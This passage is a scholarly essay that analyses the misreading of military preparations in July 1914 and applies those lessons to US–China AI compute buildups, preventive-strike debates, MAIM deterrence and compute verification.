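This evidence better supports the view that the German government knowingly accepted a continental war than the view that it had decided on one in early July. Russian mobilization mattered on either view, because it gave Bethmann the excuse he needed if he was looking for one, or showed him that the war would not stay local if he had gambled that it would.

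### Why Russia did not wait

Jack Levy calls the growth of Russian military power the most fundamental change in the European system in the decade before the war. That growth gave Germany a reason to fight early. By the same reasoning, Russia should have given way over Serbia and put off any war until about 1917, when its army reforms and new railways would be ready.

Schuker, drawing on Dominic Lieven's research, writes that Russia's war and navy ministers expected its forces to be weaker than those of Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917 or 1918. They said so privately but feared being called cowards if they said it openly. At the cabinet meeting of 24 July, Sazonov argued that if Russia gave way for the third time in five years, other powers would treat it as a state in decline and make further demands. Alexander Krivoshein, the influential agriculture minister, said that nobody in Russia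 wanted war, but the ministers doubted that concessions would bring peace.

Waiting could help Russia only if Germany allowed it. If Germany intended to fight before 1917, a Russian concession in July 1914 would have kept the peace only until the next crisis, while sacrificing Serbia and damaging Russia's reputation with its allies. Russia's leaders could therefore have decided to stop waiting without wanting a war, because they doubted that waiting would work.

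Russia responded to that doubt by starting military preparations, which made Germany's problem more urgent because German generals who had been worried about 1917 now had reason to worry about the next few days.

### Telling a preemptive motive from a preventive one

A state fights a preemptive war because it thinks an attack is imminent, and a preventive war because it thinks the balance of power is shifting against it. In July 1914 either motive would have led Berlin to fight, so we cannot infer from the decision which one drove it. But the two motives would have led Berlin to behave differently before the decision.

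We would expect leaders with a preemptive motive to follow the intelligence closely, become calmer when it improved, and welcome any sign that the other side was stopping. We would expect leaders with a preventive motive to talk more about the coming years than the coming days, and to worry that the enemy might back down. The evidence is mixed even for individual leaders. Moltke wrote about the coming days in his memorandum, but about the coming years in almost everything else. He cautiously waited for a mobilization poster before acting, yet on 1 August he was appalled at the thought of Russia backing down. Bethmann tried to stop the war at 3 a.m. on 30 July but had given up by that night.

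German war planning also fits neither definition neatly. Moltke feared losing the time his plan allowed for defeating France more than he feared a Russian invasion in the next few days. Germany also attacked Belgium and France, neither of which was about to attack it.

Better evidence would show what Berlin planned to do if Russia complied with the ultimatum. Orders to stand down, or even a discussion of how to check that Russia was demobilizing, would point strongly to a preemptive motive, while a plan to make new demands would point to a preventive one. A fuller record of what the generals told Bethmann on the evening of 30 July would also help, especially if it showed whether they mentioned the lull their own staff had reported that afternoon.

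## Why military preparations are hard to read

An army prepares to defend a country in much the same way as it prepares to attack one. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, applied this to 1914 in his book *Arms and Influence*. In passages reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), he writes that preparing for a war and starting one involved the same steps, "and that is the way they looked to an enemy". A neighbour watching those steps could estimate how soon the army would be able to fight, but couldn't tell whether it would.

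Schelling thought the danger of war in a crisis depends less on the size of the armies than on the reward for moving early and the penalty for "giving peace the benefit of the doubt". He imagined the powers of 1914 as islands, each separated from its worst enemy by a hundred miles of rough water. A defender could sink troop ships during the crossing and use its railways to meet the survivors on the beaches. So even an aggressor would do better to provoke its enemy into attacking first, and nobody would need to act on a doubtful report. In reality, Germany and Russia shared a land border, and their railway timetables made it an advantage to move early.

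### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the usual definition of a security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if it means them no harm. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. The British tended to see only the threat to themselves. Grey told Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin.

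The dilemma is worst for a state that would suffer badly if it trusted its neighbour and was wrong. Jervis writes that states able to survive a surprise attack "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". Russia was close to that position in the winter of 1912–13, but Germany was not in 1914, largely because of its own war plan. A few days of Russian preparation could not have destroyed Germany, but they could have ruined that plan.

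Jervis attributes the pressure to strike first to a general belief before 1914 that the attacker had the advantage. Both sides thought that whoever moved first could break far enough into the other's territory to disrupt its mobilization. Admirals in the same crisis, by contrast, expected mines, submarines and coastal guns to defeat an attacker, so each fleet prepared to defend itself, and the war at sea added little to that pressure.

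Later research casts doubt on part of this account. Jervis wrote that most leaders expected an easy war, but in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg cites research by Stig Förster showing that Moltke and some of his colleagues feared a long and gruelling one. Still, the pressure to move early does not depend on optimism, because a general who expects a terrible war may be even more anxious to start it on the best terms he can get.

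### Forts, mines and cavalry

If defensive preparations looked different from offensive ones, peaceful states could recognize each other and would have some warning of an aggressor. Jervis thinks observers can sometimes tell them apart, but he quotes the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who said a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at".

One practical test of whether a preparation is defensive is mobility. Military experts at a disarmament conference between the world wars agreed that weapons that could not move under their own power, or could move only after a long delay, were good only for defending a country's own territory. By this test, much of what Russia did on the German frontier during the Period Preparatory to War was defensive. The mines near Riga, the fortress at Kovno and the demolition parties at Wirballen could not threaten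 East Prussia, though the hussars at Mława could on a small scale. The test doesn't help much in judging the return of regiments from camp to barracks, because their return would speed up whatever the army did next.

The mobility test could also mislead observers in 1914 because, as Jervis points out, an aggressor needs defences to protect one frontier while it attacks across another. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would realize that France could not enter German territory, and would change their policies. Russia's mines and fortresses could likewise have held off Germany while four Russian armies attacked Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. A German officer who saw only defensive measures on his own border therefore could not conclude that Russia's plans for Austria-Hungary were also defensive.

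In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) argues that states can safely reveal their motives only under narrow conditions. Offensive and defensive forces must look different, and neither can have the advantage. If defence is much stronger, for instance, every state will choose it, so the choice reveals little about their intentions. Neither condition held in 1914. Russia could have reassured Germany by doing nothing in the Vilna district, but the district would then have been unready if Germany did mean to fight.

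### Why a government cannot simply ask

War is so destructive that two governments should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask the Russians and the British what they would do if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. He answers that each government knows more than others do about its own strength and willingness to fight, and has reasons to misrepresent both. It may exaggerate its willingness to fight to win concessions, or hide it to avoid looking like the aggressor. It may also hide its preparations to keep an advantage or to avoid exposing a weakness.

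Fearon shows the effect with a simple model in which one government announces what it would fight for and the other then decides how much to take. If an announcement reliably made the other side take less, every government would make it, whether or not it would fight. The other side therefore learns nothing from it. On 18 July Jagow wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Sazonov told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austro-Hungarian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning proved accurate, but Jagow had expected to hear it whether or not Russia would fight.

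A costly signal is an act that shows resolve because a bluffing government would be unlikely to accept the harm or risk it brings. Fearon lists mobilizing troops as a common method, along with building weapons, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. He thinks mobilization is convincing mainly because it risks war, which a determined government fears less than a bluffing one.

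Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, argues that such accounts leave out the most obvious effect of mobilization, which is to make the army stronger. Mobilizing costs the government money whether or not it fights, but it also improves its chance of winning. This makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down, so mobilization changes the government's own preferences as well as what others believe about them.

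In his model, a government's behaviour depends on how much it values what is in dispute. A government that cares little does not mobilize, and there is no war. One that cares a great deal avoids war by mobilizing so heavily that its opponent gives way. War occurs when a government cares a moderate amount and mobilizes enough to make fighting worthwhile, but not enough to make its opponent back down.

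Russia's partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary resembles this middle case. Thirteen corps were enough to alarm the German General Staff but did not make Vienna yield. The resemblance is loose because the model has only two players, while Russia was trying to frighten Austria-Hungary without provoking Germany.

### Gaining time, showing resolve and reassuring others

Governments use military preparations for different purposes, which can conflict. A preparation can gain time in case war comes, show an opponent that the government will fight, or reassure countries outside the quarrel by being visibly limited. Russia's opponent was Austria-Hungary, and the outside countries were Germany, which Russia hoped to keep out of the war, and Britain, whose support it wanted.

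| Purpose | Secret measures nobody detects | Secret measures others detect | Open partial mobilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining time | Works | Works less well, because the other side hurries too | Gains time against Austria-Hungary, but may delay a later general mobilization |
| Showing resolve | Fails, because nobody sees it | Suggests that Russia will fight, but not on what terms it would stop | Works if Vienna believes it |
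| Reassuring outsiders | Leaves Russia's assurances believable | Makes the assurances look like deceit | Works if Germany accepts that the northern districts are quiet |

Secrecy helped Russia gain time but kept it from showing resolve. Preparations that Vienna did not know about could not make it reconsider. Berlin did learn of them, but without any accompanying offer from Russia. Russia could hardly bargain over its measures on the German frontier while Sazonov was denying that it had taken any.

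The measures may also have seemed more serious because they were discovered rather than announced. A bluff works only if the other side sees it, so a government that hides its preparations is probably not bluffing. German officers who discovered the measures had good grounds for thinking that Russia was getting ready to fight, but much weaker grounds for thinking that it meant to attack, because, as Fearon's list of motives implies, a government that feels weak also has reasons to hide its preparations.

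The partial mobilization avoided some of these problems because Russia carried it out openly and left out the districts facing Germany. But leaving out those districts to reassure Berlin also weakened the threat to Vienna and left Russia less prepared for war with Germany.

Schelling describes a similar problem with early liquid-fuelled missiles. Crews could not keep a missile fuelled and ready indefinitely, and after a while it might be less ready than if they had never fuelled it. Leaders who ordered the fuelling would soon have to choose between firing and becoming more vulnerable. A partial mobilization that ran for a week or two would have put Russia in much the same position against Germany. The Russian generals' impatience for general mobilization therefore had a technical cause, but from Berlin it could easily look like eagerness for war.

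Russia converted its partial mobilization into a full one within a day, so Schelling's claim that it could not is too strong. Dobrorolsky's claim that a later change *might* have caused a disaster is more accurate.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how a government could move from waiting to fighting without ever receiving clear evidence that its neighbour was hostile.

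Suppose German leaders initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that Russia intends to fight them. They then see Russia take readiness measures, which a hostile Russia would take with probability 0.9 and a merely worried Russia with probability 0.6. In 1,000 such crises, Russia would be hostile in 200 and take the measures in 180 of those. It would be merely worried in the other 800 and take the measures in 480 of those. German leaders who see the measures should therefore put the chance of hostile intent at 180 in 660, or 27 per cent. Their estimate rises only slightly because a worried Russia would probably take the measures too.

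Next, Russia denies its military measures, and the Germans find out that the denial is false. Suppose this would happen with probability 0.8 if Russia were hostile and 0.3 if it were not. That leaves 144 of the 180 hostile cases and 144 of the 480 others, so the chance of hostile intent rises from about 27 to 50 per cent. With these numbers, discovering the lie raises the chance of hostile intent far more than the measures themselves did.

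The Germans must then decide whether to act first. If they act and Russia was not going to attack, they have started a needless war and suffer a loss C. If they wait and Russia was going to attack, they suffer a loss L from having waited, which Jervis calls the cost of being exploited. If p is the chance that Russia intends to attack, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C from acting and p × L from waiting. Acting first looks better when p is greater than C/(C + L).

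If L is half of C, this threshold is 67 per cent. But Russian preparations also make waiting more dangerous. If they raise L to equal C, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

| Stage | Belief in hostile intent | Threshold for acting first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the preparations | 20% | 67% |
| After Germany sees the measures | 27% | 50% |
| After Germany discovers the false denial | 50% | 50% |

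At the last stage the two choices look equally bad, so one more rumour could tip the decision. Without the false denial, belief would have stayed at 27 per cent, and acting first would have looked better only once L reached about 2.7 times C.

The result depends heavily on what the Germans believed beforehand. If they had started at 50 per cent, the same evidence would have raised their estimate to 80 per cent, well above either threshold. A country that can wait safely has a higher threshold. If L is only a quarter of C, the threshold is 80 per cent, which may be roughly why Nicholas II did fairly little as he watched a secret Austro-Hungarian build-up in 1912.

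The calculation depends on the loss that leaders *expect* from waiting. Moltke exaggerated to Bethmann how soon Russia could advance, which made L look larger than it was and lowered the threshold for anyone who believed him. The calculation also allows only two choices, acting or waiting. That is too simple for most crises, but closer to the truth for Germany, whose mobilization plan led straight to an attack.

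### Credibility and risk

Many writers have described the July crisis as a diplomatic process that military measures cut short. Trachtenberg thinks this is largely correct about Russia's general mobilization, but he argues that governments became interested in a settlement at the last minute only because war had become likely, and that military measures had helped make it likely. Without those measures, there might have been little diplomacy.

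He concludes that "credibility and risk are two sides to a coin". Because Russia's measures were dangerous, they could show that it was serious, whereas a safe measure would have convinced nobody. Schelling makes the same argument about bombers that take off noisily in a crisis at no real risk to themselves, writing that "the impressive demonstrations are probably the dangerous ones."

Convincing military preparations can push an opponent to negotiate, or persuade him to fight before his hostile neighbour grows stronger. Trachtenberg sees no way to tell in advance which effect will be stronger. He suggests that governments sometimes take a tough line partly to find out how hostile the other side is before they choose between negotiating and fighting.

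His main example is Bethmann's brief turn towards negotiation early on 30 July. Grey's warning had reached Berlin on the evening of the 29th and may also have prompted that turn, so the example cannot show how much Russia's measures contributed.

Fearon's model helps explain why there was so little room for error. A settlement lasts only if each side prefers it to attacking first, so the range of lasting settlements equals the two sides' combined costs of war minus the advantage of striking first. Suppose war would cost each side 15 per cent of the value of what they are disputing, and striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent. The range is then 30 minus 20, or 10 per cent of the value at stake. If striking first raised the chance from 35 to 65 per cent, the range would disappear. Fearon writes that, with a narrow range, a few costly signals were enough to commit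 both sides to war in 1914.

He doubts that the range had disappeared altogether. The same powers had been at peace with the same weapons until July, and their leaders began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis. That seems right, and it means that the choices governments made on 30 and 31 July could still have affected the outcome.

Danger can also make governments more careful. Schelling compares this to a canoe, which can be safer than a rowboat if passengers know that it tips easily. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union apparently avoided drastic alert measures, possibly so as not to make things worse. But such caution requires leaders to understand how their own preparations work and how they look to other governments. Sazonov favoured partial mobilization without knowing that the staff had no timetable for it.

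Trachtenberg also rejects the argument, made by some historians, that Germany and Austria-Hungary were to blame because they should have seen how committed Russia was and drawn back. He objects that this reasoning makes a government less responsible for a war the more firmly it commits itself, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to Germany's blank cheque.

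### If Germany already wanted war

If Germany preferred a continental war, as Copeland argues, it was not misreading anything. He calls such a state a "deadlock" player, unlike a "chicken" player, which takes risks but would rather back down than fight. In the calculation above, C would be zero or less, since German leaders would not regard the war as a loss. The threshold would disappear, and Russian preparations could explain only the timing of Germany's declaration of war and how Germany justified it.

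The objection is much weaker if the German government was willing to fight but undecided, which is the better reading of the evidence on its motives. Suppose a needless war would be only a quarter as bad as waiting too long. The threshold is then 20 per cent, which is where German belief started in the example, so even very slight signals are enough to move such a government. Leaders within one government can also have different thresholds, so evidence that Moltke hardly needed could still help him persuade Bethmann.

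In Slantchev's model, uncertainty leads both sides to mobilize, and each may then prefer fighting to backing down even though it now knows exactly what the other wants. He quotes Count Sergei Witte, a former Russian prime minister, who held that prudent preparation does not make war inevitable. Slantchev agrees that when mobilization fails to deter, war comes "for the gravest of reasons" and not by mistake. This fits 31 July fairly well, because the Germans read the red mobilization posters correctly and the damage had come from the doubts and half-truths of the previous five days.

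Even a government that is ready for war can misjudge other countries and lead them to misjudge it. Fearon argues that Bethmann hid how strongly Germany was backing Vienna because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and Grey may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. Around 26 July, Bethmann warned his assistant, Riezler, that France and Britain might not believe that mobilization meant war for Germany and take it for "a bluff which they answer with a counterbluff".

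## Whether AI compute buildups could be misread in the same way

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialized chips in large data centres. The United States and China are both adding compute quickly. Each can see the other's data centres being built but learns much less about the work done inside them, so a government judging its rival's buildup faces a problem like the one German officers had with Russian troop trains.

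### What outsiders can and cannot see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too big and hot to put underground easily. Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival could also monitor energy use, supply chains and what researchers are doing.

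Chip purchases are only partly visible. The US government lets the American company Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. American officials therefore probably know something about the buyers. They probably know much less about the chips that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, makes for its own data centres.

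Outside observers can learn a good deal about an AI data centre, as a study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images and public documents to estimate that the campus could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment. They could also see that builders had cleared villages to make room for it. They put its compute at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, and expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

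Cottier and Bye could say much less about what the compute was for. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large AI models, so they infer that much of the campus specializes in AI. They think it probably serves many kinds of users. A government would need a spy or an inspector to learn whether the Chinese army was one of those users, or what anyone was training there in a given month.

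Even an exact figure for a country's compute would not reveal how capable its AI is. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of a system's abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

National totals are uncertain too. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant files no annual report with American regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never gone public. The paper counts, building by building, more than 24 gigawatts in China, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. Intelligence agencies may have better figures than the published ones. Still, the Russian General Staff was wrong by a factor of only 1.6 in July 1914, when it counted thirteen Austro-Hungarian corps instead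 of eight.

Observers can also agree on the size of a buildup but disagree about its purpose. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) describes Chinese AI firms as racing to catch up with American ones and hoping to overtake them. But Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Both descriptions could be true, because firms and governments often want different things.

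### The argument that a superintelligence project could provoke an attack

Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. Katzke and Futerman were answering Americans who wanted a government programme to build it, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Advocates say the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and ask how a rival would respond.

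They reason that if superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to its survival. Either country might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

They see only three ways around this. The rival might not have realized what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The Americans might hide their progress, but the scale of the project makes that unlikely. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Good security would keep the rival from erasing the American lead by stealing the research, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

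Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive. By the definitions used for 1914, it would be closer to preventive, because the rival would fear being weaker in a few years more than being attacked in the next few days. That fear would resemble the German staff's worry about how strong Russia would be by 1917 more than Moltke's complaint that Germany was losing ground "by the day".

The conclusion depends on the premise about military advantage, which many people doubt. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, whose bargaining model helps explain why there was so little room for error in 1914, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity", though they note that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

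Estimates of the risk of a preventive war over AI vary widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places work by Burdette at the low end of the range and work by Hendrycks at the high end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) lists variables that would make such a war more or less likely.

Some American analysts are already discussing strikes by the United States. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, the US government should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on the data centres involved. In March 2026, during a conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show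 that data centres have become military targets, but not that anyone would start a war over them.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to create stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance through superintelligence, so no state would expect such a bid to succeed. The sabotage would start with covert interference and cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort.

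MAIM is only loosely analogous to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after it is attacked, so it can usually wait for proof. Under MAIM, a state acts as soon as it believes that a rival's project threatens its survival, so the outcome depends heavily on how well it can judge the project from outside.

A RAND researcher argues in Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He also doubts that either superpower could destroy hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how a state might attack by mistake. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a state would have only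 missiles left to threaten with. It might then fire on a data centre in the false belief that its rival was training its most advanced system there, perhaps because the rival had begun hiding its work.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in September 2025. They agreed that poor visibility could push states into attacking too early, but said that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without MAIM. They proposed reducing it by having states discuss their limits, escalate in steps and accept inspections. They also named a threshold, intelligence recursion, meaning AI that carries out AI research with no human involvement. They added that deterrence can work without exact thresholds, noting that nobody has tested how large a cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response.

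The reply concedes most of the objection about observation. Superintelligence races may well be dangerous without MAIM, but a policy under which governments prepare sabotage, and the public is expected to become more accepting of it, could make governments quicker to act on a bad report. The proposed threshold would also be hard to see from outside. Rendall and colleagues think AI has arguably begun to speed up its own development, because coding agents already do much of the engineering. An observer would therefore have to distinguish heavy use of AI in research from full automation.

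Hendrycks and Khoja also write that if a rival protected its project against sabotage while refusing to negotiate or allow inspections, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting AI from hostile states, covers the theft of trained models, attacks on infrastructure and the coercion of staff. A government worried about these threats would also harden its data centres and keep inspectors out, so this behaviour is weaker evidence of belligerence than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. German officers had the same difficulty judging Russia's intentions when it closed the fortress of Osowiec to outsiders.

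For the threats to work, each government would also have to state them consistently. *AI Security Priorities* reports that no American office is responsible for extending deterrence to attacks on AI. In July 1914 Germany's chancellor and foreign minister, speaking a day apart, differed on which Russian measures would make Germany mobilize. Officials who have never agreed on a policy could easily contradict each other in the same way.

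### Four features of July 1914

Most of this literature draws its historical examples from the nuclear age. Katzke and Futerman borrow from Jervis's work on the security dilemma, and Patell and Guest give troop mobilization as an example of a costly signal. The most direct reference to the First World War is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which AI models played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models tended to underestimate their opponents' resolve and overestimate their own power to persuade, and the paper compares this with the miscalculations before 1914. That finding is about AI models as decision-makers, so the comparisons between compute buildups and the Russian measures in the rest of this section are inferences.

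Russia began the Period Preparatory to War in secret and told its officers to avoid attention, whereas data centres usually go up in the open. CBS News interviewed farmers in Inner Mongolia about the ones being built around them, and a campus like Horinger is visible from space. But the most important step could still be secret, because a company could switch a finished data centre from serving customers to automated AI research without altering the building, and satellite images might show no change. German travellers watching railway stations missed the Russian warning order of 28 July for a similar reason. Russia then had to announce its mobilization on posters to call up reservists, but automated AI research does not require a public call-up, so no government would have to disclose it.

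The same chips can be used to train a model, serve customers or support an army, just as a regiment returning to barracks could be preparing to defend or to attack. Compute is even more ambiguous because its large civilian market can make a data centre a good investment in a country with no military ambitions, whereas a regiment at war strength earns nothing. Seeing a data centre should therefore change a rival's estimate of hostile intent even less than the Russian measures should have.

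Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out anyway, because it would need the largest data centres. Size has become a less useful sign, since the world's largest data centre belongs to SpaceX, a private company. This differs from 1914, when every unit the Germans were watching belonged to the Russian state. A company builds for its own reasons, and its government may not know what the company is training.

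Rivals may not accept that distinction, though. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Those writers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. The US government has since awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI, which makes that reading more reasonable.

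Russia could not seriously threaten Austria-Hungary without mobilizing on Germany's border too, and a compute buildup cannot be aimed at a single rival at all. If the United States builds data centres to stay ahead of China, Russia will see the same data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American promises would reassure it. They think countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models.

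The match is imperfect because a Russian corps near Warsaw could march on East Prussia, whereas a data centre poses no greater threat to the countries near it. A government can therefore offer reassurance only about how it will use its AI. Patell and Guest discuss promises to respect other countries' sovereignty, including rules to that effect written into the models. They see two obstacles. A country that would suffer for breaking a promise today may expect to suffer little once AI has made it overwhelmingly powerful, and its leaders or their aims may change before then. In 1914, Russia broke Sukhomlinov's promise not to mobilize against Germany after four days.

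The two cases differ most in how much an observer loses by waiting. In 1914 German planners were counting in days. Everlyn and colleagues describe 100 megawatts of capacity being built in China within twelve months, which is fast for construction but leaves a rival plenty of time to investigate. No plan ties the arrival of chips to an attack on a particular date. A government that is falling behind can also respond without starting a war, by building more, stealing research or trying to negotiate.

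Waiting would become more dangerous if AI began to improve itself quickly. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks the step from automated research to superintelligence could take days or weeks, which is close to the timescale of July 1914. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

A government that fears waiting may also speed up its own AI project instead of attacking. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead. An essay from the Lowy Institute similarly predicts that each side will release unfinished and unsafe AI to keep the other from doing so first. In both cases, hurrying gives the rival more to worry about.

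A government could instead make waiting safer. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare defences against weapons that a rival's AI might produce. A country that could survive a rival developing AGI first would have less reason to act on a doubtful report, which was roughly Nicholas II's position in 1912.

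### Verifying what compute is for

Katzke and Futerman argue that checks on compute would not have to be perfect. They model the race as a game in which each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0.

Suppose a government believes with probability p that its rival is holding back. It can expect 10p points from holding back too, and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so even a fairly unreliable inspection could be enough to justify it. This threshold is low because winning the race alone is assumed to be worth only 2 points, given the risks of war and loss of control. If a government valued winning alone at 9 points, it would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival was holding back.

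Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellite surveillance with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip location checks and AI-assisted data centre inspections. The assessments in the table are inferences from what each measure could detect.

| Measure | Ambiguity it could reduce | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite surveillance | Where the large data centres are and roughly how big | What anyone is doing inside them |
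| Checks on chip location | Whether chips have gone to a hidden site | What the chips are running |
| Controls built into chips | Whether they are doing a large training run | The use of older chips or chips made without the controls |
| Whistleblowers and outside auditors | Whether a company or government is hiding a project | How complete their knowledge is |
| AI-assisted inspections | What a data centre is training, and perhaps how capable it is | What the government will do with the result |

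A government could also declare its data centres and their purposes. If other governments could not check the declaration, they would have about as little reason to trust it as Germany had to trust the assurances it received from Russian ministers and generals.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets as well. Katzke and Futerman think countries could limit this problem by keeping the largest training projects away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the projects without seeing those computers. This would probably help, but it would cover only projects that a country had agreed to put at separate sites.

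Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Rendall and colleagues are more sympathetic but doubt that states would accept the monitoring. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting large data centres is the easiest measure in the table to carry out, but it may be the first to stop working, because it would then reveal little about who was close to superintelligence.

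Hendrycks and Khoja think that governments will not hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, but that the threat of sabotage could give them one. Trachtenberg's account of 1914 partly supports them, since he thinks governments became interested in a settlement only once war looked likely. His account also shows the risk of relying on fear, because Bethmann's attempt to restrain Austria-Hungary lasted less than a day. Inspectors would need much longer to agree on rules and gain access to a data centre, so governments would have to start before they were frightened enough to want inspections.
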